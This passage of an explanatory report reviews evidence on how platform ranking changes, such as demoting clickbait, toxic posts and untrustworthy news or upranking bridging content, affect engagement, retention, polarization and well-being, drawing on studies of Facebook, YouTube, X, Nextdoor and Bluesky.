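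### Tabloid videos and Facebook's holdout

YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos is a clearer case of an early loss, which reversed within three months. One such video, "World's Worst Parents", had a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time initially fell by 0.5%, a significant drop at a company whose engineers were hunting for gains of 0.2%. Goodrow writes that YouTube kept the policy anyway because it was better for viewers and reduced clickbait.

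The 2021 YouTube post adds a figure for the later gain, a rise of 0.5% over two and a half months "relative to when we didn't place any limits", but leaves out the early loss. YouTube was probably comparing watch time with that of a group that still received tabloid videos, as Cunningham and colleagues say. The phrase could also mean a comparison with watch time before the change, but that is unlikely. At 50% a year, watch time would have grown by about 9% over that period anyway, and a rise of only 0.5% would have been alarming.

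Facebook's evidence comes from its "minimal integrity holdout", the group whose ranking had fewer quality terms. Removing the terms against clickbait and against pages built to carry ads had the biggest effect. The 0.4% rise in posts viewed after a month comes from a leaked 2019 document, and the drop in activity after two years from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz, the journalist who reported on the leaked files. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop's organizers, also says that people in the holdout used Facebook less. Neither Stray nor Cunningham and colleagues give the size of the later drop, so it could be large or barely detectable.

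### Why people might click less and return more

Because clickbait wears down people's interest slowly, its cost builds up over time. Suppose a platform adds a term against it. Activity among its current users drops by 0.5% immediately, but each month the platform keeps 0.1% more of its users than it otherwise would have. After *m* months, activity compared with an unchanged group is:

0.995 × 1.001^*m*

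| Time since the change | Difference in activity |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | −0.45% |
| One month | −0.4% |
| Three months | −0.2% |
| Five months | 0% |
| One year | +0.7% |
| Two years | +1.9% |

These figures are invented, except for the one-month value, which matches Facebook's. They show that a very small but lasting effect on retention can outweigh a larger effect on engagement.

YouTube's recovery within three months was probably too fast for this process alone to explain. Goodrow attributes it to people looking for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find. Viewers may need a few weeks to discover other channels, and the recommender needs time to learn what they like instead.

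Some kinds of engagement also predict retention better than others. Workshop participants generally found that actions requiring more time, effort or intent were more valuable, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author. A feed that loses low-effort clicks but gains a few of these actions could retain more users even if total engagement falls.

Adding a quality term to a ranking algorithm may not always improve retention. The gains should be largest when the term demotes content that disappoints people after they click. Cunningham finds that partisan attacks and hate speech often keep people coming back. Demoting such content may lose users permanently, so a platform would need a reason other than retention to do it.

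### Effects on misinformation and inflammatory posts

Effects on exposure are easier to measure because they appear quickly. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by the predicted answer to a new question, "Is this post worth your time?" Views of misinformation fell by 12%, even though the question doesn't mention accuracy and sets a low standard.

Facebook also learned from clicks on the small X that dismisses a post. Users are much more willing to react positively than negatively, and a 2022 analysis found only about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. The company trained a model on this "lightweight negative feedback" to predict how likely each user was to dislike a post, and lowered the post's score when that likelihood was high.

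| Measure | Change with predicted dislikes in ranking |
|---|---|
| Prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" | −8 to −10% |
| "Worth your time" | +3.3% |
| "Helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| "Leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |

The last three rows are survey results, so an easily collected signal that users give without being asked improved answers that are hard to collect. But this signal is easier to manipulate than a survey. People can dismiss or report posts to reduce an opponent's reach, and a 2019 study found Twitter users doing this. Some platforms limit how much such signals count, or are exploring trust scores for the users who send them. A random survey is harder to abuse because nobody can choose when to receive one.

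The tests show that ranking on satisfaction can reduce some harmful content, at least for a couple of weeks. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report what either Facebook change did to engagement or retention, so the tests don't show whether the company gained or lost.

### Asking people whether they will come back

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Meta employees, reports the most detailed public test of a survey signal. The researchers designed the test with retention in mind and asked people on an unnamed social media platform how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". The question appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped, and received 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

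The researchers first checked whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day. A model that already used 28 days of each person's activity was right 78% of the time, and adding the answer raised this to 83%. Answers to "worth your time" and to a question about matching interests, both collected from separate samples, made no significant difference. Using the "worth your time" question had cut misinformation on Facebook, so a signal can help reduce harmful content even if it does little to predict who will return.

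The researchers then trained a simple model to estimate the probability *p* that a user would give a positive answer about a given video. They used it to adjust the existing ranking score:

- If *p* is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost.
- If *p* is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to how far below it is.
- Otherwise the score stays the same.

For example, with a boost of 0.10 and a penalty rate of 0.5, a video with a *p* of 0.80 would gain 0.10 points, and one with a *p* of 0.20 would lose 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20) = 0.09 points. The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosts would be correct. They accepted 60% for demotions, so about 40% of demoted videos would be ones the user wanted more of.

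| Measure over 14 days | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ± 0.026 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169% | ± 0.100 |
| Rate of skipped videos | −0.188% | ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | ± 1.3 |

The gain in sessions is tiny. Someone who opens the app five times a day would open it about one extra time every two years. The margin of error also runs almost to zero. The drop in reports and "not interested" responses is much larger and more certain, so the main benefit was that people saw fewer videos they objected to. (The paper calls all these changes percentage points, but that unit makes no sense for sessions, so they are probably ordinary percentages.)

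A five-point improvement in prediction may have had so little effect because predicting who returns is a different task from choosing what to show them. Loyal users probably say they will return regardless of what they just watched, and they do return. Their answers help a model distinguish loyal users from others, but a ranking algorithm has to distinguish between videos for the same user. The activity data would have accounted for some of this difference in loyalty, though perhaps not all.

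Likes and sessions both rose within two weeks in this test, so it doesn't follow the pattern of early loss and later gain. It also can't show whether the gains lasted. The preprint describes the method as capturing "long-term user value", but Bakhshi and colleagues (2026) claim only a link to "short-horizon retention outcomes" in the abstract of the published version.

People may also intend to return to a platform that doesn't satisfy them. Someone who regrets spending an hour on celebrity gossip every night could truthfully answer "very likely" when asked if they will return. The question may give a company a better proxy for retention but little information about whether the user is better off.

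### What companies choose to publish

The favourable cases come from a small and selected set of experiments. If platforms tested 100 quality terms that had no lasting effect on use, each at the usual 95% confidence level, two or three would still appear to increase it by chance. If companies published only those results, the public record would look much like it does now.

YouTube had a reason to publicize its result on tabloid videos. The 2021 post that reports the gain also argues that "responsibility is good for business", while critics were accusing the company of profiting from harmful recommendations. The Facebook result is more persuasive in this respect because the company didn't choose to release it. But leaks and books are selective too, and a surprising reversal after two years is more likely to be reported than a holdout in which nothing changed.

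Evidence about surveys is weaker than evidence about clickbait. Multiple platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and that others did not. A company that tries enough questions will probably find one that correlates. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no clear public evidence about this correlation. Since then, Meta has reported retention gains from its Reels survey and from the "return" question, so the new evidence comes from one company, which benefits from the conclusion.

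Selection also works in the opposite direction. If a company drops every change that reduces activity in a two-week test, it never learns whether activity would have recovered. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince colleagues that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. Companies may therefore never have released some profitable quality terms, and the published successes may be the few that had a determined defender, as Goodrow's did.

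Meta's public description of its own holdouts, *Integrity holdouts*, explains that the company temporarily leaves up a small sample of rule-breaking content to measure the effect of removing it, but gives no results. Meta delays removal by at most seven days, which is far too short to reveal an effect that took two years to appear in Facebook's quality holdout.

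## Demoting content predicted to be harmful

Platforms find insults, rumours and near-hateful posts harder to demote than clickbait because many people keep looking at them. In a 2018 note, Mark Zuckerberg observed that wherever Facebook draws the line, posts get more engagement on average as they get closer to breaking the rules, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) cite this pattern in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* to explain why platforms need ways to handle posts that stay just inside the rules.

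A platform that penalizes the posts its classifier flags has to choose how many posts to penalize and how strongly to penalize each one.

### How coverage and strength affect the cost

A penalty changes what someone sees only if it is larger than the gap between the post's ranking score and the next candidate's. The platform loses almost nothing by replacing a harmful post that is barely ahead, but when the post is far ahead, its replacement is much less likely to hold the user's attention.

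An invented example shows what follows from this. Suppose that the leads of the posts a classifier flags are spread evenly between 0 and 1 point of predicted engagement. A penalty of *d* points then displaces a fraction *d* of them, at an average cost of *d*/2 points each:

engagement lost = number of posts covered × *d*² / 2

Suppose also that the classifier flags 100 posts at a high threshold, 90% of them harmful, and 400 at a lower threshold, 60% of them harmful.

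| Invented setting | Posts covered | Penalty | Harmful posts displaced | Harmless posts displaced | Engagement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and weak | 100 | 0.2 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Narrow and strong | 100 | 0.8 | 72 | 8 | 32 |
| Broad and weak | 400 | 0.2 | 48 | 32 | 8 |
| Broad and strong | 400 | 0.8 | 192 | 128 | 128 |

Making the penalty four times as strong displaces four times as many harmful posts but loses 16 times as much engagement. Broader coverage loses less engagement for the same number of harmful posts displaced. With a penalty of 0.3, the broad version would displace the same 72 harmful posts as the narrow, strong one but lose 18 points of engagement instead of 32.

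It would also displace 48 harmless posts instead of 8. A broad, weak penalty therefore shifts some of the burden from the platform to people whose posts were harmless. It also leaves the most engaging harmful posts in place, because they have the largest leads in the ranking.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

In 2020, a Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts people would call "bad for the world" in the company's surveys, and demoted the posts it flagged. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that early tests made objectionable posts less visible but also lowered the number of sessions, or times people opened Facebook. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

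The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The result matches the pattern in the example, but Roose and colleagues give no figures for either version, so we don't know how much the stronger one reduced sessions. A 0.1% fall would justify a very different decision from a 5% fall.

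They also do not report how long the tests ran. Watch time on YouTube recovered within three months of the tabloid demotion, and sessions on Facebook might also have recovered. However, sessions are more closely related to retention than clicks or viewing time are, so an early fall in sessions is more worrying for a company.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, denied that the company ever changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and said that the newspaper's sources had no authority over such decisions. His denial is compatible with the number of sessions deciding whether Facebook keeps an otherwise good change, which is how the internal summary describes this case.

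Facebook also limited its use of a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract many hateful comments. It applied the classifier to groups but not to pages. Two people told the newspaper that the policy team had objected because the demotion would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this, saying that publishers could suffer for their followers' behaviour and that attackers could get a page demoted by filling it with toxic comments. Any classifier that judges a post by its replies has this weakness.

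### The emergency measures of November 2020

Facebook briefly made a much stronger intervention after the 2020 US election, when false claims of fraud were spreading widely. The company scores each news publisher on "news ecosystem quality", based on signals about the publisher's journalism. These scores normally play a minor part in ranking, but several days after the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to give them more weight.

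Employees told Roose and colleagues that large mainstream publishers such as CNN, The New York Times and NPR became far more visible, while strongly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. The change demoted publishers instead of individual posts, which is fast and doesn't require judging each new rumour, but also demotes a partisan page's accurate stories.

Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Rosen replied that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent". The higher weight was one of 63 emergency changes that Facebook called "break glass" measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Facebook returned to its earlier algorithm in March 2021. The exact timing of most of the 63 changes is still not public, so some may have ended sooner.

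*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used data Meta had shared on views of news links to estimate the combined effect. The researchers classified more than a thousand news sources with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after 3 November and stayed lower until early March. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

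The study had no comparison group, so changes in what publishers wrote or what people wanted to read after the election could explain some of the fall. The timing of the fall still makes the emergency measures a likely cause. If they did cause it, Facebook could substantially cut exposure to untrustworthy news without deleting it. It is unclear how the measures affected use of the platform.

### Whether the measures distorted the 2020 election study

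The emergency period overlapped with the chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Bagchi and colleagues argue that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, because the comparison group's feed temporarily contained less misinformation than usual.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. The emergency period covered about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures cut the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% on those days and left chronological feeds alone, then without them, switching to a chronological feed would still have raised the untrustworthy share, but by about 46% instead of the reported 70%. The two groups of researchers defined "untrustworthy" differently, so the correction could be larger or smaller.

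In their reply, Guess and colleagues agreed that their results apply to the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that readers shouldn't extend them to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and pointed out that the original article had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

The parties also disagree about disclosure. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) reject the charge that such research gives companies control over how variables are coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* counters that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the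 emergency measures. A company that can change the comparison group's feed during an experiment can change the result, even if everyone acts in good faith.

The same issue affects another experiment from that election. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) went beyond demotion and tested removing posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Among consenting users, exposure to these sources fell by about 70% on both platforms. Users' attitudes and beliefs didn't measurably change, even among those who had seen the most of this content.

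The average change to the feed was small, at about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). But 23% of American accounts received nearly 80% of the content from these sources, so a platform could achieve most of the reduction by changing only those accounts' feeds. Random recommendations on TipTop similarly had their largest effect on heavy viewers of toxic posts.

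Coverage was also limited, because a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged its content at least twice. According to UTS, misleading content about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the content they did flag. Even a strong penalty has no effect on a post that the classifier misses. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, which removed the signal this intervention depended on.

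### YouTube's borderline videos

YouTube has used demotion against misinformation since January 2019, when it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos. Borderline videos come close to breaking YouTube's rules or could mislead people in harmful ways, such as by promoting a fake cure for a serious illness. They stay on the site, and people can still find them through search, links and subscriptions.

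By the end of 2019, YouTube reported a 70% fall in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020), an independent audit, found a smaller change. The researchers collected the recommendations shown alongside videos from more than a thousand popular news and information channels, and used their own classifier to identify conspiracy videos. Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell sharply in the first months of 2019 and then partly recovered, ending about 40% below their level at the time of the announcement.

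The two figures can both be right, because YouTube measured viewing time while the audit counted recommendations to a logged-out viewer, and not every conspiracy theory video is borderline by YouTube's definition. In the audit, the recommendations partly recovered, which is a reason to keep measuring after a demotion begins, since creators can adapt to a classifier or the platform can relax it.

Demotion on one platform may also affect others. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain et al., 2021) found that people on Twitter and Reddit gradually shared fewer of the conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending. But Reddit users shared more of the other videos from conspiracy-oriented channels. Some of the audience may have moved to videos that the classifier didn't cover.

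### Hiding toxic posts from 742 people

Company figures on demotion usually cover how much harmful content people see, but not how much they use the platform. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) measured both without a platform's help. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group without telling them, and it kept doing so for six weeks.

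The extension used a classifier that predicts what fraction of people would call a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. According to the January 2025 draft, it hid everything that scored above 0.3, though a ProMarket article by one of the researchers gives the threshold as 0.2. The extension removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that people would have seen, and lowered the average toxicity of what remained by 73% compared with the other group.

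The *American Economic Review* has since accepted the article, and the abstract of the accepted version reports less time spent, fewer advertisements seen, less toxic writing by users and more use of other platforms. The January 2025 draft gives these figures:

| Outcome | Change when the extension hid toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9%) |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
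| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 other websites, mainly social media | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
| Toxicity of users' own Facebook posts and comments | −30% |
| Toxicity of users' own Twitter posts and comments | −25% |

At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand advertisements, the loss on Facebook comes to about 65 cents per person over the six weeks, which is a large share of what Facebook earns per desktop user.

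People partly replaced the lost time with other sites such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. If only one platform demotes toxic posts, it may therefore lose users to competitors that don't, and some of those users will find toxic posts there. If every platform demoted them, people would have fewer places to go, so each company might lose fewer users and exposure to toxic posts might fall further.

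The effect on people's own writing is similar to what Kalra found for sharing in India. Fitting Kalra's formula to these figures gives 0.22 to 0.27 for θ, the influence of the feed, compared with 0.16 on TipTop. Writing and sharing are different, but both experiments suggest that people copy some of the tone of their feed and keep most of their own.

The researchers argue that hiding any 7% of a feed wouldn't necessarily make it less engaging. They cite another experiment during the 2020 election, which cut Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources without reducing the time they spent on the site. The mix of topics also barely changed, so people weren't leaving because the extension had removed politics, for example.

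The platforms' own ranking did not adapt during the six weeks, so it kept selecting equally toxic posts for both groups and the extension kept hiding them. A platform that built the penalty into its value function could replace each hidden post with the best harmless candidate, whereas the extension showed whatever came next. A well-designed demotion might therefore reduce time spent on Facebook by less than the 9% seen in the experiment.

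### Why filtering on Nextdoor had no visible cost

Two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, seem to contradict these results. Grüning and Katsaros studied 100,000 members in each. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid comments that a member had reported and that a model predicted moderators would remove. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, because many people had read a comment before anyone reported it. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor used the Perspective classifier to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and hid those that scored 0.70 or higher. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

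Neither trial found a significant change in how often members visited, how many advertisements they saw, or how many offensive posts and comments they wrote. Grüning and Katsaros suggest that filtering may be a low-risk way to make offensive content less visible. They also suggest that the second trial rules out a weak intervention as the reason behaviour didn't change.

The second part of that argument is doubtful, because offensive posts were rare. In the comparison group, about one post view in 1,700 and one comment view in 400 were of offensive content. The filter hid about one item for every four members, apparently over the whole 60 days, which is about the same as in the first trial. The penalty was as strong as it could be, but it applied to very few items. The browser extension used a much lower threshold and hid 7% of what people would otherwise have seen.

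The estimates also don't rule out a loss that a company would care about. The reported averages and test statistics imply that sessions changed by −0.7% compared with the other group, with a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, and advertisements by −4.7%, with a margin of about 6 points. These data are compatible with a 2% fall in sessions, and YouTube's engineers were working for gains a tenth of that size.

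Grüning and Katsaros also suggest that members kept writing offensive posts because nobody told them that Nextdoor had hidden their posts. They cite a study of Facebook comments by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people who were notified that Facebook had removed a comment wrote fewer such comments later, but hiding comments silently had no effect. Feedback may well help. But the browser extension also worked silently, and its users became less toxic, so a large enough change in what people read can apparently affect what they write without any notice. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to tell users when they demote their posts.

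People may also like a feed that demotes hostile content. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a trial on the social network Bluesky of an algorithm that limited extreme and toxic posts. People saw less contentious content than with an engagement-based algorithm and had a positive experience.

### Curiosity, welfare and mental health

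If people spend less time on Facebook without toxic posts, that could mean they miss those posts and are worse off. To test this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. They showed some participants more toxic posts than others and let everyone choose whether to open the comments, which took time and earned no extra money. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%.

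The researchers then asked how much money each person would want for a future task reading similar posts. People should accept less to read posts they enjoy. There was some evidence that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, and they found the hateful post less entertaining. For a post that contained swearing but no hatred, they wanted almost the same amount as for the clean version, and they found it more entertaining.

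People may click on toxic posts that they would rather not have seen, so a fall in engagement doesn't show that hiding such posts makes people worse off. A classifier that treats swearing and hatred alike will also demote some posts that people enjoy. A narrower definition of toxicity might reduce hatred just as much while demoting fewer of those posts.

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from showing harmful posts if they make people stay longer. Harmful posts also reduce what users are willing to pay, so a platform that charges a subscription has no financial reason to show them, unless people join mainly because others have.

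A later experiment suggests that hiding toxic posts can harm mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks without most toxic posts, people's symptoms of anxiety and depression, measured with standard questionnaires, were 0.15 standard deviations worse than in the comparison group. The share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher. Mental health didn't change in a third group, for whom the extension hid the same amount of randomly chosen, non-toxic content, so general disruption of the feed is unlikely to be the cause.

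Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest effect among the possible explanations for the harm. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and almost absent among those who mainly used Reddit, where people follow topics more than friends. Hiding a friend's angry post may hide what the friend cares about and what everyone else is discussing. Treated users also compared themselves slightly less favorably with other people, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

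This effect is surprisingly large. In earlier trials, leaving Facebook for several weeks improved well-being or mental health by only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. Both results could be true if toxic posts from friends keep people connected while other parts of Facebook, such as comparisons with more successful people, make them unhappy. But the 2026 experiment involved a few hundred volunteers on desktop computers, and it needs repeating before a platform relies on it.

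It also hid posts from one person while that person's friends could still read and discuss them. If a platform demoted the same posts for everyone, the loneliness might be smaller, because fewer friends would be discussing posts the user had missed. The researchers suggest demoting posts from peers less than those from influencers and institutions, or labelling toxic posts and letting people decide whether to open them. However, the curiosity experiment suggests that many people would open the labelled posts and regret it.

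## Ranking for content that both political sides value

When a platform demotes a hostile post, it can fill the gap with whatever ranks next or look for something better, such as bridging content, which people on opposing political sides both value. The largest experiment of this kind ran in the United States around the 2024 election, and it made people slightly less hostile to the other party. It also led people to spend more time on X. The researchers argue from this that some platforms could do more good without people using them less, but the evidence for that claim is weaker than it first looks.

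### How bridging works

One way to find bridging content is to favor posts liked by people who usually disagree. Suppose 20% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans would like a post mocking a Republican senator, while 8% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans would like a post about a town recovering from a flood. An engagement ranking shows a Democrat the mocking post, because 20% is more than 8%. A bridging ranking might score each post by the lower of its two rates. The flood post then ranks higher, 7% to 1%, no matter how many Democrats like the mocking post.

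Several platforms have measured how diverse a post's audience is, and Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants commonly believed posts with more diverse audiences tend to be better. In an internal 2020 study of comments, Facebook found that content with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than content with a politically uniform audience. The signs of quality included less engagement with bullying comments and more helpful and respectful language. A likely reason is that people rarely approve of insults to their own group, so requiring approval from both groups removes many insults without a classifier for hostility.

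Twitter built its fact-checking system, now called Community Notes, on the same principle. Users write notes correcting misleading posts, and the system favours notes that people on both sides of a dispute rate as helpful. Twitter's researchers found that these notes did better at correcting false information.

Agreement between the two sides doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, since both can make the same mistake. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment that compared a bridging algorithm with one designed to make a group's judgments more accurate. The bridging algorithm increased consensus between liberals and conservatives in some cases, while the accuracy algorithm improved participants' factual judgments.

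Another way to find bridging content is to score the text itself for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. Experimental versions of Google's Perspective, the toxicity classifier used on TipTop and Nextdoor, do this. Text scores work even for a post nobody has seen yet, but a classifier can learn the wrong thing, as when one meant to detect nuance mostly detected long comments.

### Reranking feeds without the platform's help

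Outside researchers can test such rankings with a browser extension. When someone opens X, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends their text to the researchers' server. The server scores the posts and returns them in a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. The toxicity-hiding experiments used a similar extension that only hid content.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. The control group's posts passed through the same server, which returned every feed after half a second, so loading time could not explain any difference between the groups.

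The method doesn't need a company's permission, but it misses a good deal:

- It works only in a desktop browser. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only about nine minutes a day on the three sites.
- It can reorder only what the platform sends, usually a batch of about 50 posts that the platform's own optimizer has already chosen. Advertisements and pictures without text stayed where they were.
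- Like other small trials, it gives politicians and publishers no reason to write differently.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, argues that a platform would therefore see larger effects if it adopted these rankings itself. It adds that less polarized people also share less polarizing material, which would spread the benefit. This is plausible, and Facebook's experience in 2018 shows how quickly publishers adapt. But creators could learn to imitate the signals, for example by attaching a touching personal story to every post.

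### Five rankers on three platforms

The team held a competition for ranking algorithms and had a panel of academics judge the entries. It chose three and added two based on Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded. Each participant received one of these five "rankers" or stayed in the control group:

- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by their average score for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
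- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracted points for toxicity and for divisive rhetoric such as scapegoating and moral outrage.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations.
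- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The two Perspective rankers can order the same comments differently. Suppose a thoughtful but furious comment scores 0.6 for bridging qualities, 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.5 for toxicity, while a polite but dull one scores 0.3, 0 and 0. *Uprank Bridging* puts the furious comment first, 0.6 to 0.3. The other ranker subtracts half of the divisive rhetoric and toxicity scores, which leaves the furious comment with 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.15 and puts the dull one first with 0.3.

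The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and the analysis covers 9,386 people. The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Quality of experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
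| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Of the five rankers, *Diverse Approval* is the closest to the principle behind Facebook's comment study, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. But it used a language model to predict what each party would value instead of using real people's reactions, and the team did not systematically validate those predictions, so the result doesn't refute the principle. The five estimates are also too imprecise to show that any ranker was better than another.

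### Less polarization and slightly worse experiences

With all five rankers combined, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure compares how warmly people feel towards each party's voters and how comfortable they are having friends from each party. On a 100-point feeling thermometer, people rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other on average, and the rankers reduced that gap by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization.

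The effect is still very small. A randomly chosen treated person would be less polarized than a randomly chosen untreated person about 51% of the time. Part of the estimated change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which is not obviously an improvement.

Participants reported slightly more trust in other people, by 1.7 points out of 100. Support for political violence, empathy for the other party and well-being didn't measurably change. News knowledge didn't either, even for people whose feeds contained extra news. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between disliking the other party and supporting undemocratic behaviour, so a small fall in dislike may not strengthen democracy much by itself.

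People's experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that combines reports of negative experiences and content that is "bad for the world" with reports of meaningful connections and learning something useful. Most of the decline came from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds. The team suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read, and admits that it didn't test the rankers on users first. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks like the most promising of the five, because it only rearranged existing posts and reduced polarization about as much as *Add News* without significantly worsening people's experiences.

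### How firm the result is

The team decided before the experiment to combine all five rankers in its main test. This was sensible because the effects were small and each ranker had only about 1,400 users. The combined test shows whether rankings of this general kind can reduce polarization, but the result can be positive even if some of the five rankers have no effect.

The polarization result only just passed its statistical test. If the rankers had no effect, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 2%, and the team had planned to test ten main outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and none had really changed, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test. A strict correction for ten tests requires a probability below 0.5%, which the decline in people's experiences meets but the polarization result doesn't. The 1.5-degree change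 in the thermometer gap, taken alone, doesn't meet even the usual 5% level.

Many people also dropped out. The team screened over 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension. Of those, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January. In both the treated and control groups, about 53% of participants answered at least one follow-up survey, so the rankers don't seem to have driven people out of the study. The comparison between the groups is therefore probably fair, but the results describe people who were willing to stay.

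The polarization result also reflects less than six months of treatment. The two Perspective rankers started in early September, and the other three started a month later, except on Facebook, where they started on 21 October. The estimate combines the final survey with an earlier one, taken just before the election, that more people answered. For the three later rankers, that earlier survey came only one or two weeks after the Facebook feed changed. Stray and colleagues argue that the experiment was long enough to show lasting effects, but their argument is more convincing for time spent than for polarization.

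### A shorter and stronger test on X

A more concentrated experiment found a slightly larger effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in November 2025, 1,256 X users used an extension for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile political posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others, while control groups kept their usual order.

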